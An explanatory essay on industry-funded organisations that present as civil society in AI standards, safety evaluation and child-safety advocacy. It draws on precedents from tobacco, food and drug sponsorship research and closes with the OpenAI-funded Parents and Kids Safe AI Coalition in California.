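# Industry-funded organisations presenting as civil society in AI standards and safety evaluation

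## What separates civil society, industry bodies and independent evaluators

Non-profit organisations do much of the work of writing standards for artificial intelligence (AI), testing AI systems and campaigning on AI safety. Companies that build AI founded some of these organisations and fund or staff many others. Such an organisation may speak for the public, its sponsors or both, and a legislator or journalist who relies on it has to work out which.

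TechNet, an American trade association, is an easy case because lawmakers who meet it know that it speaks for companies. TechNet's *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation on the New Mexico legislature's website, introduces the association as "the voice of American innovation" and puts its membership at 100 businesses. Its members have included companies that build AI models. TechNet has announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have joined. TechNet's *Member Announcements* also includes Pinterest. TechNet (2026) listed OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, among the participants in TechNet Day, an event that brought together executives and policymakers.

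The Youth AI Safety Institute is harder to classify. It operates under Common Sense Media, an American non-profit concerned with children and technology, and its stated mission is to make AI safer for kids. Common Sense Media lists the institute's "industry-related funders" as Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit affiliated with OpenAI) and Pinterest, alongside a longer list of philanthropic donors. Anthropic and Pinterest have therefore backed both bodies, while OpenAI joined the other body and its affiliated foundation funds the institute. The institute acknowledges that it tests some of its funders' products but claims complete editorial independence over the results it publishes. Common Sense Media said at the launch that the institute alone was responsible for its standards and evaluations.

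### Six kinds of organisation

Legal form does not settle the difference between these two, since trade associations are usually non-profits as well. No single law fixes the terms either, so some working definitions help:

- A civil society organisation is a non-profit body that speaks for a public or social interest and is neither part of government nor an agent of business.
- An industry body is an organisation that companies founded or govern in order to pursue their shared interests, whatever its legal form.
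- A front group presents itself as independent while a sponsor that it does not plainly disclose funds or directs it.
- A multi-stakeholder body has companies, academics and civil society groups among its members.
- A standards body writes agreed technical rules, for instance on how to test a system or what records to keep, which others follow by choice or because a law refers to them.
- A third-party evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety practices.

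These categories overlap, because some describe whom an organisation speaks for and others describe what it does. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, is both a multi-stakeholder body and a standards body. Peter Willetts writes in *What is a Non-Governmental Organization?* that the conservation charity WWF took the lead in forming the council in 1993, and that companies that take part gain an endorsement of their products as environmentally friendly. A "third-party" evaluator is simply one that is not the developer, whoever paid for the evaluation.

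### Labels in the literature on NGOs

Most of the vocabulary for company-backed non-profits is older than the AI industry. It grew out of the term non-governmental organisation (NGO), which came into use through the United Nations Charter of 1945. That term means only that an organisation is not part of government, and writers have since formed new terms by adding letters to the abbreviation.

One of the resulting acronyms, BINGO, has several meanings. It is an official, neutral category at the UN climate negotiations, where the UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* lists business and industry NGOs (BINGO) separately from environmental NGOs (ENGO). The glossary *NGOs, NGDOs and CBOs*, which names Hari Srinivas as its contact, defines a BINGO as a body that business groups set up to represent their collective interests. Its entry for BONGO (business-organised NGO) is nearly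 identical, but adds that such a body may also provide services to its members. Some lists expand BINGO as "business-friendly international NGO", which suggests sympathy with business but not control by it.

In openDemocracy's *Dissecting global civil society*, the international relations scholar Marlies Glasius uses "BINGO" pejoratively, placing BINGOs among the "NGO mimics" and equating them with astroturf, the American term for an artificial grassroots campaign. She says they are most common in environmental forums, where they argue that sustainable solutions work best by and with the market. Conservation writers use the term to mean a big international NGO, as in Current Conservation's *A brief guide to (Conservation) NGOs*. The term can therefore refer to an openly registered trade association, a disguised lobby or a large wildlife charity.

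"Market-oriented NGO" is looser still, as is the rarer MANGO (market advocacy NGO). The phrase can mean that an organisation argues for market solutions or light regulation, or that it is funded by business. An organisation can fit one sense without the other, so the label is useful only when the writer says which is meant. For example, a think tank funded by small private donations could oppose all AI regulation, and a safety group that gets most of its budget from developers could lobby for strict rules on them.

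### The dispute over the "true" NGO

Willetts (2013), who taught global politics at City University in London, doubts that anyone can draw the line these labels imply. In *The Voice of Which People?*, he counts any organisation as an NGO if it has, or is eligible for, consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council. The council grants that status almost automatically, so the definition covers nearly everything, though it excludes direct agents of individual governments, criminal groups, violent groups and bodies whose primary purpose is profit. Commercial interests may establish an NGO, and he holds that no generally agreed definition can separate "true" NGOs from the rest.

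UN practice supports Willetts's case for counting industry federations as NGOs. Individual companies can seldom gain access under the rules for NGOs, but he notes that non-profit federations of companies, such as the International Chamber of Commerce, have had it since the UN's earliest days. The Global Climate Coalition, a commercial grouping that opposed reductions in oil consumption, had observer status at the climate negotiations. More fundamentally, Willetts argues that "public interest" is a contested idea, since what one person considers the public interest another may consider special pleading. He says that people who want to reserve access for "proper" NGOs want to admit the groups they support and exclude the others. He adds that campaign groups also have interests of their own to protect, including reputation and income.

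Yaziji and Doh, in *NGOs and Corporations*, think NGOs can be usefully divided by whom they benefit. In a self-benefiting NGO, the people who contribute money or labour belong to the group it is meant to benefit. Examples include trade associations, labour unions, chess clubs and Alcoholics Anonymous. In an other-benefiting NGO, such as Amnesty International, the contributors are outside that group, or the benefit is spread across a wide part of society. Yaziji and Doh separately divide NGOs by whether they provide services or advocate, and by that measure a trade association and Amnesty do the same kind of work for different people.

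Yaziji and Doh say that members of a trade association can see whether it serves them and stop paying if it does not. They add that the people an other-benefiting NGO serves rarely pay for it, so it can serve them badly and still survive as long as its contributors remain convinced of its value. This matters for AI because a developer that contributes to a child-safety group can withdraw its money, an option the children do not have.

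That same group also shows a weakness in the scheme, which classifies organisations by their *intended* beneficiaries. A developer that pays for child-safety testing may want to protect children, win trust for its products or head off stricter rules, quite possibly all at once, and outsiders have no good way to tell. The glossary's labels sort organisations by founder, which requires less guesswork about motives. But a founder's influence can fade over the years, and a funder can have a lot of influence without a seat on the board.

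The two sides are closer than they look. In openDemocracy's article, Glasius concedes that a moral test for separating good from bad civil society may not do justice to reality. Willetts treats markets and civil society as separate sectors, and insists that anyone who writes about civil society should say whether the term includes economic actors. Willetts is probably right that no definition will separate worthy groups from unworthy ones. But it may still be possible to find out who founded a group, who pays for it and who directs it, and those facts are more useful to a legislator weighing testimony than a verdict on whether the group is a "true" NGO.

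### What the civil-society label is worth

Some forums reserve places by category. The UN's Commission on Sustainable Development, as Willetts describes it, sorted participating organisations into nine "Major Groups", with business and industry in one and NGOs in another. Each annual session opened with presentations from the groups relevant to that year's agenda. A company-backed organisation that took an NGO place would give business a second voice and dilute everyone else's. NGOs that blamed companies for poverty and environmental damage protested furiously when the UN's website put its links to business and to NGOs on a single civil society page, and the UN changed its wording.

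The civil society label also gets an organisation a more favourable hearing. Yaziji and Doh observe that the public holds other-benefiting NGOs in high moral regard, as selfless workers for the public good, and is sceptical of organisations that advocate for their own members. They offer this as a broad generalisation, not a survey result, but it fits how companies behave. Companies would have little reason to let a children's charity speak for them if legislators and reporters discounted it as heavily as a trade association.

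Charities also have a tax advantage over business leagues. In the United States both can be exempt from income tax, but only gifts to charities are deductible as charitable contributions. Charitable status also limits lobbying, which is one reason campaigners often set up a second organisation under a different section of the tax code. Charitable status does not require independence from business. A charity can take all its money from one company's foundation and keep its status, though it must meet rules on how broad its support is if it wants to avoid being classified as a private foundation.

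### How money can act without a false result

A sponsor can change what the public learns about a product in five main ways, even if every researcher involved is honest and every number is correct.

The simplest way for a company to sway the published evidence is to choose whom to fund. Suppose ten research groups study whether chatbots harm teenagers, and each publishes one paper a year. Six sincerely believe the harm is serious, and four that it is slight. If a company gives the four enough money to double their output, they will publish eight papers a year to the other groups' six. A reader who counts papers will then conclude that most research finds the harm slight, even though no group has changed its view.

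Sponsors can also choose what evaluators test. A developer might pay for tests of whether its model will explain how to make a weapon, but not for tests of whether it keeps teenagers online late into the night. The weapons tests may be excellent, but readers can't see the gap from any one report, because each report describes only the tests that someone ran.

An evaluator cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer grants access, and the kind of access limits what it can find. A chat window, for example, reveals less than a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Because the developer can refuse access next time, it has some influence even over an evaluator that does not take its money. Financial dependence, the share of an organisation's resources that comes from one party, is a better measure when it includes free services such as computing credits, but it still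 omits the value of access, which does not appear in the accounts.

Another difference is editorial control, the power to decide what is published about a finding and when. A contract may let the sponsor veto a report, or only let it check a draft for errors. Delay alone matters, because a critical result published six months after a product launch has lost most of its use to buyers. Some restrictions are justified (an evaluator should not publish working instructions for defeating a model's safeguards), so a confidentiality clause is weak evidence of sponsor control until one knows what it covers and who decides what to withhold.

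The last way is anticipatory caution, in which the recipient guesses what the funder would dislike and avoids it without being told to. Willetts describes how this works with government money. An NGO designs its own programme, and so looks independent, but designs it to make a grant more likely. There is no obvious reason why company money would work differently. Willetts also gives a case of influence in the opposite direction, in which the International Planned Parenthood Federation and other NGOs pressed governments into adopting population programmes. He concludes that an observer cannot tell who is influencing whom without detailed knowledge of the relationship.

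This is difficult because the five leave very different traces. A publication veto is written into a contract, which can be disclosed or leaked. Caution leaves no record, and the staff who practise it may not be aware of it. Researchers have statistically compared sponsored and unsponsored studies on tobacco, food and drugs. Such comparisons can detect the combined effect across a field but cannot show what happened inside one organisation. Some NGOs avoid the problem by refusing the money. Amnesty International does not accept direct government funding for its normal activities, because even the appearance of control would damage a human rights group.

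### Concealed sponsorship and disclosed dependence

Critics of company-funded non-profits often conflate two complaints. One is that the organisation hides its sponsor, so its audience misjudges who is behind what it says. The other is that the organisation depends on its sponsor, which gives it a reason to treat the sponsor leniently whether or not the funding is publicly known.

An organisation can conceal a funder without depending on its money, or depend on a funder it openly names. A campaign that hides a donation worth 2% of its budget misleads its audience, even though it could return the money and carry on. An institute that lists its funders on its front page does not mislead anyone about who they are, but it may still be unable to survive without them. Plain disclosure remedies concealment if it reaches the people the organisation is trying to persuade; a name in an annual filing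 does not help someone who saw only the leaflet. Disclosure does not reduce dependence, which requires other funders, longer grants or a contract that gives the sponsor no control over publication.

The Youth AI Safety Institute names its funders on its website but does not give amounts, so readers can tell that it may depend on them but not how much. Dependence also does not establish bias. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that Common Sense Media has rated OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk". Neither rating is favourable, which is evidence against the idea that funders buy praise. The ratings are weaker evidence against subtler effects, such as influence over what is tested, and one cannot observe what they would have been without the money.

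### Five questions to ask of any organisation

Auditors and lawyers have formal tests of independence, with thresholds and prohibited relationships. Before applying any of those, it helps to have answers to five plainer questions:

1. Who founded it? Founders write the first mission statement and usually pick the first board. A body that developers created to pursue their shared interests is an industry body, even if it later admits outsiders.
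2. Who pays, and what share of the total? A list of names is a partial answer. Amounts, the length of the grants and the value of any free services show whether the organisation could afford to lose a funder.
3. Who governs? The people who matter are those who can appoint the board, dismiss the director or change the mission. A funder may have none of these powers, and a company that gives no cash may have one of them through a board seat.
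4. Who controls publication? This covers vetoes, review periods and confidentiality terms, and also who decides which results never become a report.
5. How does it describe itself? The description has to be the one that its audience actually meets, in a leaflet, a hearing or a press release. Concealment shows up as a mismatch between that description and the facts about founders, funders and control.

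## What research on tobacco, food and drug sponsorship found

An organisation's website usually lists its founders and often its funders. It is much harder to find out who decides what to publish, or what happens to a branch or grantee that displeases a sponsor. The organisations that test AI are young, and little of their correspondence is public. Food, tobacco and drug companies have paid for science and advocacy for decades, and litigation, leaks and freedom of information requests have made some of their internal papers public.

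### The International Life Sciences Institute

Alex Malaspina, a former senior vice-president of Coca-Cola, founded the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) and was its president for many years. ILSI is a network of 18 non-profit bodies that work on nutrition, food safety and toxicology, each with its own topic or region. It is a charity under American tax law and says openly that industry funds it. Critics mostly dispute what it says about the effect of this funding. Suzanne Harris, then its executive director, said that ILSI had no "hidden agenda", and that drawing on industry, government and academia kept its work balanced and directed toward the public good. ILSI also says that none of its bodies lobby or make policy recommendations.

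Much of the evidence against that account comes from emails. From 2015, the American consumer group U.S. Right to Know sent five freedom of information requests for the correspondence of people who had openly taken food industry money and whose jobs were covered by state disclosure laws. It received 17,163 pages. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019), in *Are industry-funded charities promoting “advocacy-led studies” or “evidence-based science”?*, compared those pages with ILSI's description of itself. Two of the researchers read every page by hand, and one of them, Gary Ruskin, works for U.S. Right to Know.

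Malaspina wrote many of the quoted emails. When the US government issued dietary guidelines that were bad for makers of sugary food, he wrote to a large group that included Harris, calling the guidelines "a real disaster" and saying they had to prepare to "mount a strong defence". Elsewhere he described the International Food Information Council, a science communication charity, as a kind of sister organisation that passed ILSI's facts on to the media. He also congratulated a former Coca-Cola employee on planning the studies that had persuaded governments to lift their bans on the sweetener saccharin.

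The most damaging email concerns ILSI's Mexican branch, which had sponsored a conference on sweeteners where soft drink taxes came up. Malaspina wrote that ILSI was suspending the branch "until they correct their ways". If he was right about the reason, ILSI suspended a branch for letting people discuss a policy that its sponsors disliked, and other branches would have noticed.

The rest of the correspondence is better evidence of what Malaspina thought ILSI was for than of what its scientists did. Harris was one of many recipients, and being on a mailing list does not imply agreement. The saccharin studies may have been sound. Steele and colleagues accept that they may not have received every relevant document, and they did not try to build a statistical sample. They looked for passages that contradicted their interpretation and posted the emails online so that others could check it.

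Several of the emails are about the World Health Organization (WHO). Malaspina wanted it to work with ILSI again and to consider changes in lifestyle, as well as sugary food, as a cause of obesity. A University of Washington professor advised him to start with an issue on which ILSI and the WHO already agreed. According to *Pushing partnerships*, a second study of the institute, people at the WHO had questioned ILSI's dealings with industry, including tobacco companies, as early as 2000. By 2017 ILSI no longer had official relations with the WHO, which now regards it as a private-sector entity.

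Some people kept personal ties to ILSI after institutional ties had ended. Steele and colleagues report that the toxicologist Alan Boobis chaired ILSI's board while he also chaired a United Nations panel on residues of the weedkiller glyphosate. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, was a major ILSI donor, and the panel's final report contained no conflict of interest statements. *The architecture of the state was transformed*, a study of food industry lobbying in Colombia, reports that academics who worked with the local ILSI branch took part in policy making without disclosing the link. That account relies on a newspaper article. The branch's members in 2019 included Coca-Cola, Nestlé and Unilever, so a reader could have found the industry connection by looking up the branch, but only if they already knew the academics worked with it.

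The confectionery company Mars, one of ILSI's sponsors, left the organisation at the end of 2018. A Mars vice-president said the company no longer wanted to be involved in "advocacy-led studies". ILSI still maintained that its work was evidence-based science.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International, the only company behind the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, set it up in 2017 and promised it US$80 million a year for 12 years, according to *Heated tobacco products*, a critical account of the company's strategy. The foundation said that it gave grants for medical, agricultural and scientific research to end smoking. Philip Morris was then launching products that heat tobacco instead of burning it, and the foundation funded research on such products. Its stated purpose therefore overlapped with the company's sales plan, though that does not make the purpose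 insincere. A smoker who cannot quit may well be better off with a less harmful substitute, and the foundation could argue that someone should fund research into whether that is true.

The foundation called itself independent and named Philip Morris as its funder. Critics responded by citing its governing documents. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, a study of news coverage, notes that under those documents the company's funding depended on the foundation working toward the foundation's stated goals, and that the foundation's president appointed the board, whose members each received US$50,000 a year. Grant agreements commonly include such a funding condition to stop recipients from spending the money on something else. The condition matters more when the recipient has no other funder and the goals suit the donor's new products.

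*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) compared the foundation's conduct from 2017 to 2021 with a published list of methods that companies have used to influence science. It found marked similarities, including the production of research friendly to the tobacco industry. The researchers also looked for behaviour the list did not cover, because a search for known methods is likely to find some. Their method can show a resemblance to earlier campaigns, but not who inside Philip Morris, if anyone, asked for a particular study.

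Most health organisations acted before that evidence was available. In January 2018 the deans of 17 North American schools of public health announced that they would not work with the foundation, because they considered its funding tobacco money, which their schools already refused. A year later the foundation invited the WHO's executive board to work with it on reducing cigarette use. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* records that 120 organisations and 182 individuals urged the board to decline. *Public health round-up* reported that the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declined and advised governments to do the same.

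*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* calls the foundation a proxy for the tobacco industry and attributes the refusals entirely to its funding, not to the merits of its arguments. Such a rule is easy to apply because nobody has to guess at motives or find a flaw in a paper, but it excludes good research along with bad.

Researchers who refuse industry money directly can still receive it through another organisation. In 2020 a doctor published an article about smoking and COVID-19 in the journal *BJGP Open*. He declared that neither he nor the research centre where he was a paid director had received tobacco industry money. A *Correction* (2021) stated that the centre had received grants from the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris funds. He had no specific funding for the article and wrote it in a personal capacity. Even so, the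 company was linked to him through two organisations with non-profit-sounding names, the foundation and the centre, and his declaration did not name the company.

### Drug and device trials

Histories like these show that sponsors sometimes interfere, but not how often sponsorship is associated with different findings. Medical researchers can estimate this. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare their funding, and that trials in the same field are often similar enough to pool. Researchers can then study the effect of company money on the medical literature much as they would study the effect of a drug on a patient.

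*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) is the largest analysis of this kind. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, and pooled 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices in total. Company-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent trials of a treatment reported favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would do so.

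The evidence on side effects is weaker. An earlier version of the review, which covered 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to report harms, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to show whether this was true.

A ratio of 1.27 has several possible causes, some of them innocent. A company may fund trials only of drugs that already look promising. It may also test its drug against a weak competitor or too low a dose of a good one, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. Poor technique does not seem to explain the ratio, since Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored trials did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Because companies do not choose which trials to sponsor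 at random, the review cannot show how much of the gap each cause accounts for.

The later study *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* suggests that results differ between trials that companies fund alone and those they fund in part. Among 409 prominent trials with industry sponsors, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those that companies funded alone and in 80% of those where they shared the cost. Both figures are high, partly because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works. Here too, the funding may not cause the difference, because a public funder may prefer to join trials whose outcome is in real doubt.

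### Company donations and comments on regulation

Influence on policy is harder to measure than influence on trials, because lobbying seldom leaves a full record. American federal agencies are an exception, because they must publish proposed rules and consider the comments they receive. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the tax filings of large companies' foundations. In the sample, 892 companies submitted 16,008 comments, and 11,002 non-profits that had received grants from company foundations submitted 52,488.

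One example from Bertrand and colleagues shows why the problem is difficult. In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. The next year both told a regulator that a proposed mortgage rule would shut out borrowers who could not afford a large down payment. The researchers do not allege deception, and given its mission, the institute could easily have objected without the bank's money.

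To get around this, they compared each company and non-profit with the same pair in other years. Their basic model, in words and symbols, is:

C = β₀ + β₁D + pair effect + year effect + error

C indicates whether the company and the non-profit commented on the same rule in a given year, and D indicates whether the company's foundation gave to the non-profit in that year or the year before. The pair effect controls for anything constant about the two, such as a shared interest in housing. β₁ then measures how much more often they comment on the same rule in the year of a donation or the year after than at other times.

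A pair commented on the same rule in only 0.175% of pair-years. A recent donation was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. The increase was still 46% in a stricter model that allowed for yearly changes in each organisation's activity. In that model, donations made the year *after* the comments had no such association, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because both organisations were busy at the time.

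Bertrand and colleagues then measured how similar the wording was. A non-profit's comment was closer to its recent donor's by 4.7% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much similarity normally varies between comments). When they compared each non-profit and donor pair only with itself, the figure was 6.1%, but this was statistically significant only at the weakest conventional threshold. Both effects are small. They found no sign that grantees were using a donor's vocabulary to argue against it, but the test also did not show that the tone of grantees' comments moved closer to the donor's.

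Regulators seemed to pay more attention to a company's comment when a group it had recently given a grant also commented. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters cited such companies 33% more often. The similarity measure covers only this discussion, because the rule's legal text is too terse to compare with a comment. A company may therefore have received a longer reply without changing the rule.

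In the working paper, Bertrand and colleagues (2018) concluded that corporations "strategically deploy charitable grants to induce" favourable comments. In the journal version, they more cautiously offer two explanations. Non-profits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may find non-profits that already agree with them and fund them when a comment would be useful. The economists lean towards the first, since the second requires companies to time their gifts very precisely. Both practices can mislead an official who does not know about the grant, because the donor is partly responsible for a comment that looks independent. The second requires no dishonesty from anyone, as with the company in the previous section that funds only researchers who already think its product is safe.

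Some individual cases show funders' influence more clearly. According to Bertrand and colleagues, who draw on press reports, the Florida conference of the civil rights organisation NAACP received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014 the conference filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material, and its director later said that it had to support the utility's positions if it wanted the money. The coal company Peabody stopped donating to the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal. Coca-Cola gave $1.5 million to the Global Energy Balance Network, an anti-obesity group, while one of the company's executives edited the group's mission statement and had a say in choosing its leaders.

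Save the Children's motive is less clear. It dropped its campaign for soda taxes in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, but the timing alone does not establish that the money was the reason. All these cases became public through leaks, court cases or investigations, so they are a poor guide to how common such arrangements are.

### Counting corporate capture in AI

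Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew on the literature about tobacco, oil and drug companies to list 27 ways AI companies and sympathetic governments might cause it. They then coded 100 news articles against the list and recorded 249 instances, with none in 11 of the articles.

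None of the 27 patterns is called a front group, and none is specifically about hiding a sponsor. The closest ones are:

- funding or sponsoring outside research and education;
- sponsoring events to promote the company;
- organising small businesses, or the associations that represent them, to oppose a policy;
- setting standards in a consortium that leaves out other affected groups;
- "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety without acting like one.

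The ten most common patterns made up half of the instances, and all ten involved shaping public debate, evading the law or influencing officials directly. The small-business and consortium patterns, which are classed as market influence, were not among them. They may still be common, because reporters can cover a lawsuit or a minister's speech on the day it happens but can report a disguised sponsor only after someone has discovered it.

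The choice of articles also made a large difference. Researchers had collected 25 of them because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, describes all 100 as stories about the summits and negotiations, which makes the sample sound more uniform than it was.

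Two members of the team coded each article separately. They chose the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and entirely different patterns for 35, then discussed their differences until they agreed on a final list. Some disagreement was inevitable because several categories require a judgement about the company. A coder who marks a company as "playing victim" has to decide that its complaint about unfair rules is unjustified, and a company's claim that its data practices are lawful can be coded as "misinterpret laws". The 249 instances are therefore judgements about news stories, and a team with more sympathy for the companies would have recorded fewer. Birhane and colleagues say that the study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether any of the patterns changed a regulation. The study is more useful as a list of patterns to look for in a particular organisation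 than for its totals.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The findings about organisations apply best to AI because they don't depend on what the sponsor sells. An AI developer can stop funding a critical non-profit as easily as a coal company can, and funding through an intermediary can hide its name in the same way. An official reading a non-profit's comment on an AI bill is no better able to tell whether the non-profit received a grant from a sponsor than an official reading a comment on mortgages.

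The WHO's blanket refusal to deal with the tobacco industry is harder to copy in AI. Cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended, and an international treaty already aims to limit the political effects of tobacco industry philanthropy. AI has no such treaty, and an evaluator that refused all dealings with developers would often be unable to test models before release.

The Cochrane ratios should not be applied to AI tests. They come from thousands of fairly similar trials in which a good result for the sponsor was clearly one showing that the drug worked or did no harm. AI evaluations differ in their models, questions and scoring methods, and there is no standard form for declaring support. It is also less obvious which result a developer wants. A high score on difficult cybersecurity tasks could help sell a model but also delay its release.

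Drug trials have a further safeguard that most AI tests lack. Researchers register a trial and write a protocol, setting out what they will measure and how, before they see the results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the full protocol was available for 359 of the 409 industry-sponsored trials and the statistical plan for 336. These documents let readers check whether a company changed its main measure during the trial. An AI evaluator can usually alter the prompts, allow the model more attempts or drop a test that went badly, and readers of the final report will have no earlier plan to compare it with.

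However, sponsored trials with an available protocol were no less likely to favour the sponsor. Results did so in 90% of the trials with a protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company can register a trial that compares its product with a weak rival, then follow the protocol exactly. Similarly, an AI developer could announce an easy test in advance and report the score accurately.

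AI tests are easier to repeat than drug trials. Once a model is on sale, a university group can rerun a published test in days, without recruiting patients. This works only if the questions are public and the developer has not changed the model since the original test, and the repeat comes too late to affect the decision to release the model.

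## The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition in California

In early 2026, the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had asked child-safety groups to endorse rules for chatbots in California, and that some groups agreed before learning that OpenAI was paying for the campaign. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) describes the Standard's findings in detail. Zukas writes for the blog of Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software and so has a commercial interest in arguments about online age checks.

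### Two rival ballot measures

The campaign grew out of two bills about companion chatbots, AI systems that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed state senator Steve Padilla's SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Newsom vetoed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. He feared that the bill could amount to a total ban on minors using such products, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Common Sense Media had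 sponsored AB 1064. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports.

Campaigners in California who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law directly to voters. Common Sense Media did this in autumn 2025 with a measure that revived much of the vetoed bill. In December OpenAI filed a competing measure, which Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026) describes as largely reflecting existing law. Each measure provided that if both passed, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. OpenAI's measure could therefore have displaced stricter rules even if voters had approved both, and critics accused the company of filing it for that purpose.

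### The alliance of January 2026

On 8 January 2026, Common Sense Media filed a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Zukas writes that on the same day three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political action committee, a body that raises and spends money for campaigns.

Common Sense Media (2026) publicly announced its alliance with OpenAI on 9 January, under a headline that named both organisations, and described itself as the measure's author and OpenAI as a supporter. *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*, in The News International, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would commit at least $10 million to the ballot campaign. That is more than three times the roughly $3 million that Futurism says the company spent on lobbying in 2025. It is still small for a Californian ballot campaign, since ride-hailing and delivery companies spent $200 million on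 one measure in 2020.

The merged measure would have required AI companies to:

- use "age assurance" technology, which estimates whether a user is under 18, and apply protective settings to those who seem to be;
- submit to independent audits that look for risks to children, with the results going to the state attorney general;
- assess those risks themselves every year, including the likelihood of "severe harm";
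- give parents controls over their children's use, and alert them to signs of self-harm;
- stop targeting advertising at children, and stop selling minors' data without a parent's consent;
- prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children, simulating romance with them or claiming to be sentient.

The attorney general would have enforced these rules through investigations and financial penalties.

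Both sides had made concessions. Common Sense Media dropped a ban on smartphones in schools and, more importantly, a ban on minors using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. The chatbot ban would have applied based on what a product could do, as the vetoed bill did, whereas the merged measure focused mostly on whether a company had put safeguards in place. OpenAI accepted independent audits, which SB 243 does not require and the company's December measure, modelled on that bill, would not have added.

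Common Sense Media's founder and chief executive, James Steyer, said that joining forces was better than confusing voters with competing measures. He told KQED that his group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties, and that he would use whatever combination of strategies got them into law. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that parents should be able to control how their children use AI. He also said that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered to OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate".

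Lehane gave his explanation to a reporter on the day of the announcement, which suggests that OpenAI did not set out to hide the partnership. The explanation also shows why the campaign might later have preferred to put its partner's name first, since OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over ChatGPT, including four that blamed it for a suicide.

### What the child-safety groups were told

The campaign began writing to child-safety groups in February. Its emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only on an attached flyer, in small print that the law required. The description was accurate, because Common Sense Media had written and filed the measure, but it left out who was paying. Zukas does not report whether Common Sense Media approved the wording.

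That month Common Sense Media met groups that opposed the measure. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then put it on hold and turned to the Legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, which dates the coalition's founding to this change of plan. Zukas gives an earlier date, 8 January, for the committee, so OpenAI may have repurposed an existing committee.

In March, public affairs firms working for the committee emailed groups asking them to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", and presented this as a community-led effort. By then, even the small print no longer appeared. The emails also named the offices of some Assembly members as collaborators. Those members told the Standard that they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill, and one office did not know who belonged to it. The coalition launched publicly on 17 March, listing 14 member organisations.

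| Date (2026) | Document | Did it name OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Common Sense Media's announcement of the merged measure | Yes, in the headline |
| February | Emails to child-safety groups | No, they named only Common Sense Media |
| February | Flyer attached to the emails | Yes, in small print |
| March | Emails asking groups to endorse policy principles | No |
| March | Coalition's homepage and membership page | No |

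The law may explain why the small print disappeared. California requires committees that campaign for ballot measures to name their largest donors on printed advertisements, but that rule probably does not cover an email asking a charity to endorse some general principles. If so, the campaign named OpenAI to these groups only while the law required it. That may have been lawful, but it suggests that the campaign saw no advantage in telling them.

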